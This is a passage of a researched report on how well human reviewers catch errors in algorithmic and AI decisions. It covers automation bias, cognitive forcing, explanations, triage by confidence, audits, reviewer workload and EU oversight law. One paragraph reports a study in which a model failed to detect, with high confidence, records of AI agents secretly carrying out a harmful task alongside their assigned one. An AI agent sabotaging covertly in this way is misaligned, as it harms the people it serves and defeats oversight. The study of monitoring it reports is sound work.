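But people who judged first showed no sign of relying less on the model's worse predictions. Green and Chen scored each prediction against what happened later, which depends partly on chance, so even a very good reviewer would have struggled to rely less on the worse ones. The experiment therefore supports judging first as a way to improve average accuracy, but it doesn't show that judging first helps reviewers catch the worst errors.

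### Making people stop and think

Judging first is a kind of *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting people so they think a decision through instead of accepting the first plausible answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" (*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 2026).

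In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. The AI was wrong in a quarter of the questions.

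The table gives the share of participants who picked the right ingredient to replace. The figures for when the AI was right are estimated from the other two rows.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the answer right despite wrong advice, but people who had it still did much worse than people with no AI. It made no significant difference to overall accuracy. If the estimated 5-point loss in accuracy when the advice was correct is real, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time.

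This experiment is unusually relevant because the AI's errors were large. Each meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrate than the rest, and when the AI was wrong, it suggested replacing a low-carbohydrate ingredient instead. The mistake was visible in the photograph. Forcing therefore helped people catch large errors, though they still missed most of them. The experiment had no subtle errors, so it doesn't show that forcing works better on large ones.

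The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly, so it is unclear whether recording a judgement adds anything to a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex than a plain explanation. Across all the designs, they handled wrong advice best with the ones they liked and trusted least. An organisation that chooses review software by asking reviewers what they prefer may therefore end up with software that helps them catch fewer errors.

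Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may mostly help people who enjoy mental effort. That was true of the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement ingredient. But people who enjoyed effort less also improved at noticing which ingredient the AI had overlooked, from 9% to 26%. This improvement matters more than the result for the complete task when a reviewer's job is to notice errors.

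Forcing measures don't work in every setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. This may be because a patient's file can contain little that would expose a bad forecast, whereas an extra half-minute with a photograph can help a reviewer spot an overlooked ingredient.

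A gentler form of forcing gives people only part of an explanation, so they have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this made people rely less on wrong suggestions in experiments where they looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected written English. People can check the answers to both tasks themselves, so the method might help less with forecasts.

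### Arguments instead of a verdict

Software can also give the reviewer arguments for and against each option without recommending one. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues tested this in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) with 450 people in Germany who reported illegal posts on an imitation social network. Participants had to say which provision of German criminal law each post broke.

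A third of the participants had no AI assistance. For another third, the AI highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. For the final third, the AI listed arguments for and against several provisions without highlighting any. Each participant with AI assistance saw two illegal posts, one with correct assistance and one with a planted error.

| | One suggested provision | Arguments for and against |
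|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Right when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point gain is very large. The 4.7-point loss on correct advice wasn't statistically significant, but the study wasn't precise enough to rule out a loss of that size. If the loss is real and the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time, listing arguments would lower overall accuracy.

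The comparison may overstate how much the list of arguments helped, because the planted error was milder in that format. The AI gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision and weaker ones for its rivals, but it never recommended that provision, so participants had no verdict to override. The main accuracy analysis also leaves out the people who had no AI, so it doesn't show whether the arguments were better than no help.

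This experiment varied how far off the AI's errors were, which most experiments on presentation do not do. In a near miss, the AI pointed to a closely related provision, such as incitement to crime when the post was hate speech. In an overbroad error, it pointed to a related provision that was too broad. In an out-of-scope error, it pointed to a provision that had nothing to do with the post.

Arguments helped most with near misses, the errors that reduced reviewers' accuracy the most. For near misses, the odds of choosing the right provision were about 11 times as high with arguments as with a single suggestion. For overbroad errors, they were roughly 4 times as high. (Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong.)

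The published estimates imply that the odds of catching out-of-scope errors were about 0.8 times as high, which is hard to reconcile with Sekwenz and colleagues' statement that the advantage was present for every kind of error. The estimate is imprecise, but the benefit was clearly much smaller for these errors, probably because people with a single suggestion already caught many of them.

So this measure seems to help with subtle errors but add little on the largest ones. That may not be a weakness, since the subtle errors were the ones people were missing. But Sekwenz and colleagues didn't rank the errors by harm, and although people chose provisions better, they didn't act more proportionately. When the AI's error was overbroad, 92% of people who saw arguments chose a severe penalty, such as removing the post, compared with 81% of those who saw one suggestion, a difference that could be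 due to chance.

Other experiments also suggest that seeing the AI's verdict is much of the reason reviewers miss its errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different kinds of AI help. Showing them only the evidence the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI judged correctly. On claims it got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no measurable harm. The kinds of help that raised accuracy most when the AI was right also lowered it most when the AI was wrong. These results cover only claims on which the AI had low confidence, so they don't show what happens when it is wrong with high confidence.

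Showing more than one answer isn't enough to get this benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people who saw an AI's two most likely answers did much better on questions the AI answered correctly, but not meaningfully better on those it got wrong. This imbalance didn't appear when people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers.

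### When explanations help

An explanation can expose an error, but it can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing. The effect depends largely on how hard the explanation is to check. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking took less effort than doing the task, according to *AI Watchdog*'s description of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023).

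The debt-collection assistant that Worledge and colleagues built meets this condition because it quotes the passages it relied on. A statement that a defendant's age raised the risk score doesn't meet it, because confirming the age doesn't show the judge whether the score is right.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let people inspect the steps behind a chatbot's claims about data. Wrong claims seemed less accurate to people who had citations than to people who had the computer code or no explanation, and correct claims seemed more accurate with citations than with no explanation. A good explanation should have both effects. However, the experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed, not whether people would have overridden them.

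Explanations that merely give reasons have done worse in recent experiments:

- In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% overall. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with an explanation and 40.0% without one, so there is no sign that explanations helped them to catch errors.
- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw a prediction and then an explanation of it. The explanation left their accuracy at 33.7% when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.
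- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more often, largely on the questions it got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

Green and Chen also tried listing the facts that had pushed each risk score up or down, but this didn't make people more accurate. People who saw these lists relied more on the model's better predictions in the loan task, as they should, but more on its worse predictions in the bail task.

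None of these experiments on explanations compared large errors with small ones. An explanation may expose a large error if it includes the faulty fact, as it might have in Allegheny County. But if the error comes from information that the software lacks and the reviewer doesn't know, even an accurate explanation will make the recommendation look sound.

### When stated confidence helps

Software can also display a confidence level with its recommendation. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that confidence levels made people more likely to follow correct suggestions and less likely to follow wrong ones. Questions from the AI that prompted people to think had a similar effect, while written explanations made little difference. But in the experiment with photographs of meals, adding a confidence percentage when the AI's confidence was low worked no better than an explanation alone.

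Percentages may be part of the reason reviewers miss errors. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* says that people often struggle to use them and suggests labels such as "low", "medium" and "high" instead. The idea is worth testing, but the article doesn't report a test of it.

A bigger worry is that showing a reviewer the machine's confidence may help them catch only its low-confidence errors. Suppose a machine makes 100 errors, 80 with low confidence and 20 with high confidence, and a reviewer who can't see its confidence catches half of each. A reviewer who can see it might catch 70% of the low-confidence errors and 20% of the high-confidence ones. The total caught would rise from 50 to 60, but the number of high-confidence errors caught would fall from 10 to 4.

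That would be a bad trade-off if the high-confidence errors did the most harm. A fault like Allegheny's could easily produce such errors, because receiving a zero by mistake would not in itself lower the software's confidence in its score. An organisation should therefore check the confidence levels of its system's most harmful past mistakes before adding a confidence display.

### Accountability

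People may check more carefully if they have to justify their decisions. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this in a simulated flight task. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation bias errors than the others. The experiment didn't compare mild errors with severe ones.

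What reviewers are accountable for probably matters a great deal. If they have to justify only their overrides, the easiest way to avoid trouble is to accept the recommendation. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag, which may have created this kind of pressure. Officials who want to change a RisCanvi rating also need someone else to validate the change. This could help explain why they so rarely disagree with it, although the 3.2% figure alone isn't enough to tell.

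An organisation could avoid this pressure by asking reviewers to give reasons for a random sample of all their decisions, including those where they agreed with the machine.

### Second reviewers

A second reviewer will probably catch some errors that the first one missed, but the effect on the final decisions depends on how their disagreements are settled. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that each reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and wrongly changes 5% of the correct ones. Suppose also that two such reviewers work separately and make independent mistakes. In the last column, a missed error is counted as 20 times as harmful as an added one.

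| Rule | Errors missed | Errors added | Total errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 45 | 85 | 845 |
| Either of two can override | 16 | 88 | 104 | 408 |
| Both must agree to override | 64 | 2 | 66 | 1,282 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree before overriding the machine results in the fewest errors but the most harm. Organisations that require a second signature on every override are using this rule, which also misses the most machine errors. Letting either reviewer override the machine results in more errors than the machine made alone, but less than half the harm of a single reviewer.

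Real second reviewers probably add less than this, because the cases a machine gets wrong are often hard for people too, as the data from Berger and colleagues suggest.

Having two reviewers work side by side may not help. In a related flight experiment, reported in *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong directives and to miss problems that the automation hadn't flagged. Two people who share a screen can make the same mistake, so the experiment is weak evidence about reviewers who judge separately.

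### Training and feedback

The same flight experiment tested training about automation bias. The training reduced how often people followed wrong directives, but not how often they missed problems the system hadn't flagged. Similar training may therefore help a radiologist question a false alarm, but not find a bleed that the software overlooked.

Feedback can even make people less accurate. Green and Chen told some participants the actual outcome after each prediction, and these participants predicted less accurately than people who saw the risk score without feedback. Many had begun to answer 0% or 100%, apparently because each defendant either did or didn't break the rules.

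Feedback seemed to help much more in the experiment with coding agents, probably because a defect in code is a definite mistake that a person could have found, whereas the outcome of one bail case is mostly chance. Feedback on planted errors would have the same advantage, because the organisation knows that each one was wrong when the reviewer saw it. The organisation could also plant the kinds of error that would do serious harm in real use, so that reviewers practise catching those.

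## When is a reviewer worth having, and which cases should reach one?

Better screens and training can help a reviewer catch more of the machine's errors. But even a reviewer who catches most of them may introduce more errors than they fix, by changing correct outputs to wrong ones. Whether this happens depends partly on how often the machine is wrong.

### The break-even point

If e is the machine's error rate, h the catch rate and f the false-override rate, review removes a share eh of errors and adds a share (1 − e)f. It lowers the number of errors only if it removes more than it adds, which means:

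**h ÷ f > (1 − e) ÷ e**

The right-hand side is the number of correct recommendations for every wrong one. A machine that is wrong 10% of the time makes nine correct recommendations for each wrong one, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong recommendation as to spoil a correct one.

| Machine's error rate | h ÷ f must exceed | Highest tolerable f if h is 60% |
|---|---|---|
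| 25% | 3 | 20% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |

A reviewer who catches 60% of a machine's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct decisions has a catch-to-override ratio of 12, so review reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. If an update cuts the machine's error rate from 10% to 5%, the same reviewer will, in every 1,000 cases, fix 30 errors and add about 48.

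Equally skilled reviewers can have very different ratios. The reluctant, balanced and quick reviewers in the earlier table all have a sensitivity of about 2.0, but their ratios are roughly 26, 5 and 2. The reluctant reviewer reduces errors if the machine is wrong more than about 4% of the time, while the quick one reduces them only if the machine is wrong more than a third of the time.

(All of this compares review with letting the machine decide alone. If the law forbids that, the real alternative may be a person working without the machine.)

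### Harm and the cost of checking

Counting errors is enough only if they all do the same harm. Let M be the average harm of a machine error, A the average harm of an error the reviewer adds, and k the cost of checking one case, all in the same units. If the catch rate is the same for mild and serious errors, review is worth its cost when:

**e × h × M − (1 − e) × f × A > k**

If checking were free and a machine error did 20 times as much harm as an error added by the reviewer, the ratio needed at a 2% error rate would fall from 49 to about 2.5.

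A reviewer can therefore be worth having even if they make decisions less accurate on average. Suppose a machine gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, with 15 small errors that do 1 unit of harm each and five serious ones that do 50 each, for a total of 265. A reviewer who catches 60% of each kind and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct recommendations will fix 12 errors and add 49, so the number of errors rises from 20 to 57. But if the added errors do 1 unit of harm each, total harm falls from 265 to 155.

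If the 12 errors the reviewer caught were all small, total harm would instead rise to 302. The benefit also depends on the errors the reviewer adds being mild. If each did more than about 3.2 units of harm, the reviewer would do more harm than good.

The reviewer prevents 110 units of harm over 1,000 checks, or 0.11 per check. If a unit of harm costs $30, each check is worth up to $3.30, which pays for about five minutes of work at $40 an hour.

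### Do people and machines do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are highly relevant to human reviewers.

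People working with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by an average of 0.23. An organisation that knew which was better, and cared only about the performance the experiments measured, would on average have done better using that one alone.

The average hides a large difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them, by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one study, two of which are shown here:

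| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. People must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes about birds to raise accuracy from 73% to 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but it would mean that reviewers are least able to improve machines that outperform them.

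Combinations of people and automated systems lost 0.27 standard deviations on decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. They gained 0.19 on creating content such as text or images, but that gain wasn't statistically significant. Reviewing a risk score or a diagnosis is much more like a decision task.

The losses do not seem to be limited to older systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a loss of 0.35 standard deviations in experiments with generative AI, compared with the better of the person and the AI alone. Almost none of these experiments were in the earlier analysis. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the earlier analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested that the losses were confined to older systems.

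The newer analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 included how the AI performed on its own. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. This makes the loss less certain than the number of results suggests, though it agrees with the earlier analysis.

In the newer analysis, people and AI did better when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. The experiments weren't designed to test this, so other differences between them could explain the result. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of the earlier data, found that explanations were associated with gains when people also received feedback on outcomes, and with losses when they didn't. It describes the overall benefit of feedback as tentative.

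Neither meta-analysis weights errors by harm. A reviewer who lowers average performance but stops the worst errors would count as a loss in both.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

An organisation can use triage by confidence, in which the machine decides the cases where its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a reviewer. If the machine tends to be more accurate when it is more confident, the reviewer's cases will have a higher error rate than the full set, which makes the break-even condition easier to meet.

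Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. It marks 1,000 cases as doubtful, and these contain 140 of the errors. The reviewer again has a catch rate of 60% and a false-override rate of 5%.

| | No review | Review of all cases | Review of doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Machine errors fixed | 0 | 120 | 84 |
| Machine errors left | 200 | 80 | 116 |
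| Errors added | 0 | 490 | 43 |
| Total errors | 200 | 570 | 159 |

Errors nearly triple if the reviewer checks every case, but fall by a fifth if the reviewer checks only the doubtful ones, which takes a tenth of the work. The error rate among the doubtful cases is 14%, so review reduces errors there if the reviewer corrects wrong decisions at only about six times the rate at which they overturn right ones, or more.

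But 60 of the 116 remaining machine errors are in cases the machine was confident about. Reviewers see only the doubtful cases, so better training or a better screen can't help them catch any of these 60.

If a missed error does more than about 12 times the harm of an added one, reviewing everything leaves less total harm than triage, even though it leaves far more errors. This comparison leaves out the cost of the 9,000 extra checks. It also assumes that the reviewer does as well on cases where the system is confident as on the rest, although errors in those cases are rare and probably harder to notice.

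Triage can also account for the stakes by applying the condition to each case separately, with e as the chance that the particular recommendation is wrong. Suppose one recommendation has a 40% chance of being wrong and would do 1 unit of harm, while another has a 0.5% chance and would do 1,000 units. If the same reviewer checks both, and each error the reviewer adds does 1 unit of harm, checking the first reduces harm by about 0.2 units on average and checking the second by about 3. A rule based on confidence alone would send the reviewer the first case, even though checking the second prevents more harm.

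### When confidence is a poor guide

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found very little benefit from using confidence to decide which questions to send to people. A language model and a panel of online workers answered 952 test questions on subjects including science, long documents and deception by AI systems. The model was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the workers' majority answers. Sending some questions to the workers based on confidence raised accuracy to 69.3% at best, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

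The workers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Sending exactly those questions to the workers would have raised accuracy to almost 78%, but the model's confidence was too similar on its right and wrong answers to identify those questions.

On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Some of these questions involved records of AI agents that might have been secretly carrying out a harmful task alongside their assigned one. The model misjudged about 40% of those records while its confidence stayed high. This is a serious weakness for triage, because a missed act of sabotage could do far more harm than a wrong answer about science.

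The study also tested people on the questions where the model was least confident. On 122 of these, unaided people were right 28.4% of the time and the model 37.7%. A triage rule therefore needs to predict how well both the person and the model will do.

People who saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, did better mainly when the model was right. The table gives the figures.

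| | No help | Top two answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points |
| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points, not significant |

With this help, people were right 38.3% of the time, about as often as the model. But when the model was wrong, they adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

The participants weren't experts, so specialists might do better, and the study used only one model. People and the model also seemed to catch different errors. In one set of conversations, the errors only people caught involved social manipulation, such as coaxing out someone's email address, while those only the model caught involved technical threats, such as suspicious links. Sending cases to people by type might therefore work better than sending them by confidence, though these errors were few.

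### What a random audit can and can't do

An organisation can look for confident errors by checking a random sample of the cases that the machine decided alone. In the example with 10,000 cases, auditing 450 of the 9,000 confident ones would find about three of the 60 errors, even if the auditors caught every error in the sample. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would have to check about 7,500 of the 9,000 cases to remove half of the 60.

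So a random audit estimates the number of confident errors but removes few of them, and the estimate is rough when errors are rare. If auditors find three errors in 450 cases, the true number among the 9,000 could plausibly be from about 12 to 175. A sample of 450 also has a 5% chance of containing none of the 60 errors.

Audits are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. More than three-quarters of the scores in Allegheny County's revised data were wrong, so recalculating just 20 randomly chosen scores would probably have exposed the problem. An organisation worried about rare, serious errors can check a larger share of the cases in which a mistake would do the most harm.

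US states audit food benefits at random, although the auditors mostly check decisions by caseworkers rather than automated systems. Every month, they re-interview a random sample of households that receive benefits and collect new information. The federal government uses the results to estimate how much each state overpays or underpays. Some states also have experienced staff check selected applications before paying. They can correct a mistake in time this way, but they learn less about the mistakes in other cases.

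Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used the audit data to simulate different ways of choosing which applications to check. One ranked households with a statistical model by their risk of a payment error. Another used AI to flag specific discrepancies, such as wages that didn't match a payslip. Getting a state's error rate below 6%, the level at which states must start to pay part of the benefits, typically cost about seven times as much with the risk scores alone as with the scores and flags combined.

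The simulation used imaginary AI flags. It assumed that checking a flag takes half as long as searching a whole category of the file and succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%. The cost advantage held under many changes to these assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that AI can flag such errors reliably.

The simulation also assumed that AI can't flag an error that leaves no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, flags alone couldn't bring the error rate below 6%, however much time staff spent on them. Risk scores could, because they can pick out a household that resembles others that had errors, even when nothing in its own file looks wrong. So if cases are chosen in more than one way, an error that one method misses may still reach a reviewer.

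### Giving advice only when it is likely to help

An organisation can also have a person judge every case but show them the machine's advice only on some. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online workers, who each predicted whether 50 defendants would break the terms of their release. The workers first made their own prediction for each defendant. Software trained on earlier people's predictions then showed them the algorithm's risk score only if it estimated that the score was likely to improve on that prediction.

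The software showed workers the score in 37% of cases. Their final predictions were roughly as accurate as the algorithm's and more accurate than those of people who always saw the score after making their own prediction. They were also more likely to adopt the score when they saw it. When the score differed from their own prediction, they changed their answer to match it exactly 74% of the time, compared with 31% for people who always saw it. These percentages come from different sets of cases, but people who received advice at random times also followed it more when it was rarer.

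However, selective advice reduced one kind of mistake and increased another. When Noti and Chen counted any predicted risk above 30% as high, people with selective advice wrongly rated 23% of the defendants who kept to the terms of their release as high-risk, compared with 38% for people who always saw the score. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42%. If the worst error is to release someone dangerous, selective advice could do more harm despite being more accurate overall.

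Withholding advice can also keep reviewers from setting aside what they already know. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), McLaughlin and Spiess asked 1,083 people to hire from a list of invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had data only on personality type. Applicants for engineering jobs were always good, so participants needed advice only on the others.

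| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| From the algorithm that was most accurate alone | 76.2% |
| From that algorithm, but withheld for some personality types | 78.8% |
| From an algorithm designed for the non-engineers | 81.6% |

The algorithm designed for non-engineers gave worse advice about engineers, but people could override it because they knew engineers were always good. The algorithm that was most accurate on its own therefore wasn't the most useful to a person with private information. The task was unusually favourable, since the designers knew exactly what participants knew and told them how good applicants were in each job.

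### How many cases can one reviewer handle?

Sending more cases to a reviewer can reduce the number of errors they catch. In the example with 10,000 cases, suppose the organisation doubles the reviewer's load to 2,000, and the extra 1,000 cases contain 20 more errors. If the heavier load cuts the catch rate from 60% to below 52.5%, the reviewer will catch fewer errors than before and will probably introduce more errors of their own.

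*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a person approving a coding agent's actions. The simulation used 125 possible actions, such as deploying software or deleting files, which Turan had labelled as safe or dangerous. A guard program scored each action's risk and either let the action through or sent it to the reviewer.

The imaginary reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, the reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%.

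| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending every action to the reviewer let through more dangerous actions than sending about two-thirds of all actions. But this is a model, not a study of people. Turan acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has measured how quickly people who approve agents' actions tire. The modelled fall from perfect to 20% within about 40 reviews is severe, and a reviewer who tired more slowly, or could hand over to a colleague, might do best by checking everything.

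The direction of the effect is plausible given the evidence on approval fatigue, but the two-thirds figure isn't a target for real systems. To find the right number, an organisation would have to vary its reviewers' workload and measure how many errors they catch at each level.

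## What does the law ask of human reviewers, and how can their work be tested?

An organisation has to know how many errors its reviewers catch before it can choose a sensible workload for them. European law requires human involvement in many high-stakes decisions but contains very little about measuring what that involvement achieves.

### What the two European laws require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

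The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a company could escape the rule by having an employee rubber-stamp each decision (Laux, 2023, *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*). Europe's data protection authorities have responded that oversight must be meaningful, not "just a token gesture". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. Article 22 may therefore still apply when an employee makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

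Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems whether or not a person makes the final decision. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) has separate duties under Article 26. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues summarise these in *Challenges of Human Oversight* as assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and supporting them.

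Article 14 names automation bias and requires providers to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of it. This is a modest requirement, since people can know about the bias and still have it. In the flight experiment described earlier, training about the bias reduced one kind of error but not the other. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn radiologists about over-reliance, but the hospital decides how many scans they read in an hour.

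The article barely addresses the errors that reviewers add. Laux reports that the European Parliament wanted to tell people not to interfere where doing so would increase the risks or make the system perform worse, but the final text has no such limit.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either of them can stop a false match. This version of two-person review missed the fewest errors in the earlier table. But EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do a great deal of harm.

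### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Public authorities can have longer for systems already in use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the compliance deadline for systems intended for them.

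The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. The regulation also softened a training duty, so organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

One of the delayed standards covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such standards will help providers show that they comply. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry open until 7 October. It includes a clause on testing for automation bias, which could make the duty to be aware of this bias measurable.

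But StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the draft as primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A provider's test with fresh volunteers may reveal little about tired staff at a busy agency. Deployers will probably have to do their own testing if they want to know how well their reviewers perform. (Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, also has a guideline on Article 14.)

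### A narrower rule in California

Other laws require that a person make a particular decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision.

The software can still approve care by itself, so the law reserves the reviewer's time for denials, the decisions most likely to hurt a patient. But it doesn't set a minimum time per case, so a physician could in principle sign hundreds of denials a day.

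### Do oversight rules protect flawed systems?

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. If so, the policies give the public a false sense of security. A government can adopt an algorithm with known flaws on the grounds that a person will correct them. When the algorithm hurts someone, the agency and the software company can blame the person who approved its output.

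The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) makes a similar case. It warns against common assumptions about oversight, including that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, that automation doesn't influence people's judgement, and that reviewers have real authority to disagree.

One of its examples is Poland's employment offices, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to people on welfare, but their managers set targets for the number of notices. In both cases, reviewers had formal authority to intervene, but their employers gave them reasons not to use it.

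These examples can't show how often oversight fails, because the EDPS chose them to illustrate failures. Some are also poor examples of failed oversight. When an algorithm lowered about 40% of British students' predicted exam grades in 2020, the outside advisory group had no power to change it, so the case doesn't show that reviewers with that power would have failed.

The EDPS cites better evidence from an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. It studied 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions, some with recommendations from a fair AI system and others from an unfair one. Those who received fair recommendations were no more inclined to follow them than those who received unfair ones. Participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

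Green's claim about people is too sweeping. Allegheny's hotline workers made good decisions despite faulty scores, and the law students who checked debt-collection paperwork caught most of their assistant's mistakes. But his remedy doesn't depend on that claim. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works. If review works in some places and fails in others, agencies have even more reason to find out whether theirs works.

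#### Other reasons to have a reviewer

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price give a partial reply in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), arguing that a person in the loop may serve purposes other than correcting errors. AlgoSoc's *Designing a ‘fair’ human-in-the-loop* (2025) lists the eight roles they identify, which include slowing a system down in useful ways and the dignity and accountability roles mentioned earlier.

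Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for an operation. The patient may deserve to speak to someone who can explain the refusal and listen to her objections, even if that person decides no more accurately than the software. This is a good reason to involve a person, but it doesn't justify relying on that person to catch errors. The reviewer's job would also have to include talking to patients, since signing 300 files a day without speaking to any of them does little for their dignity.

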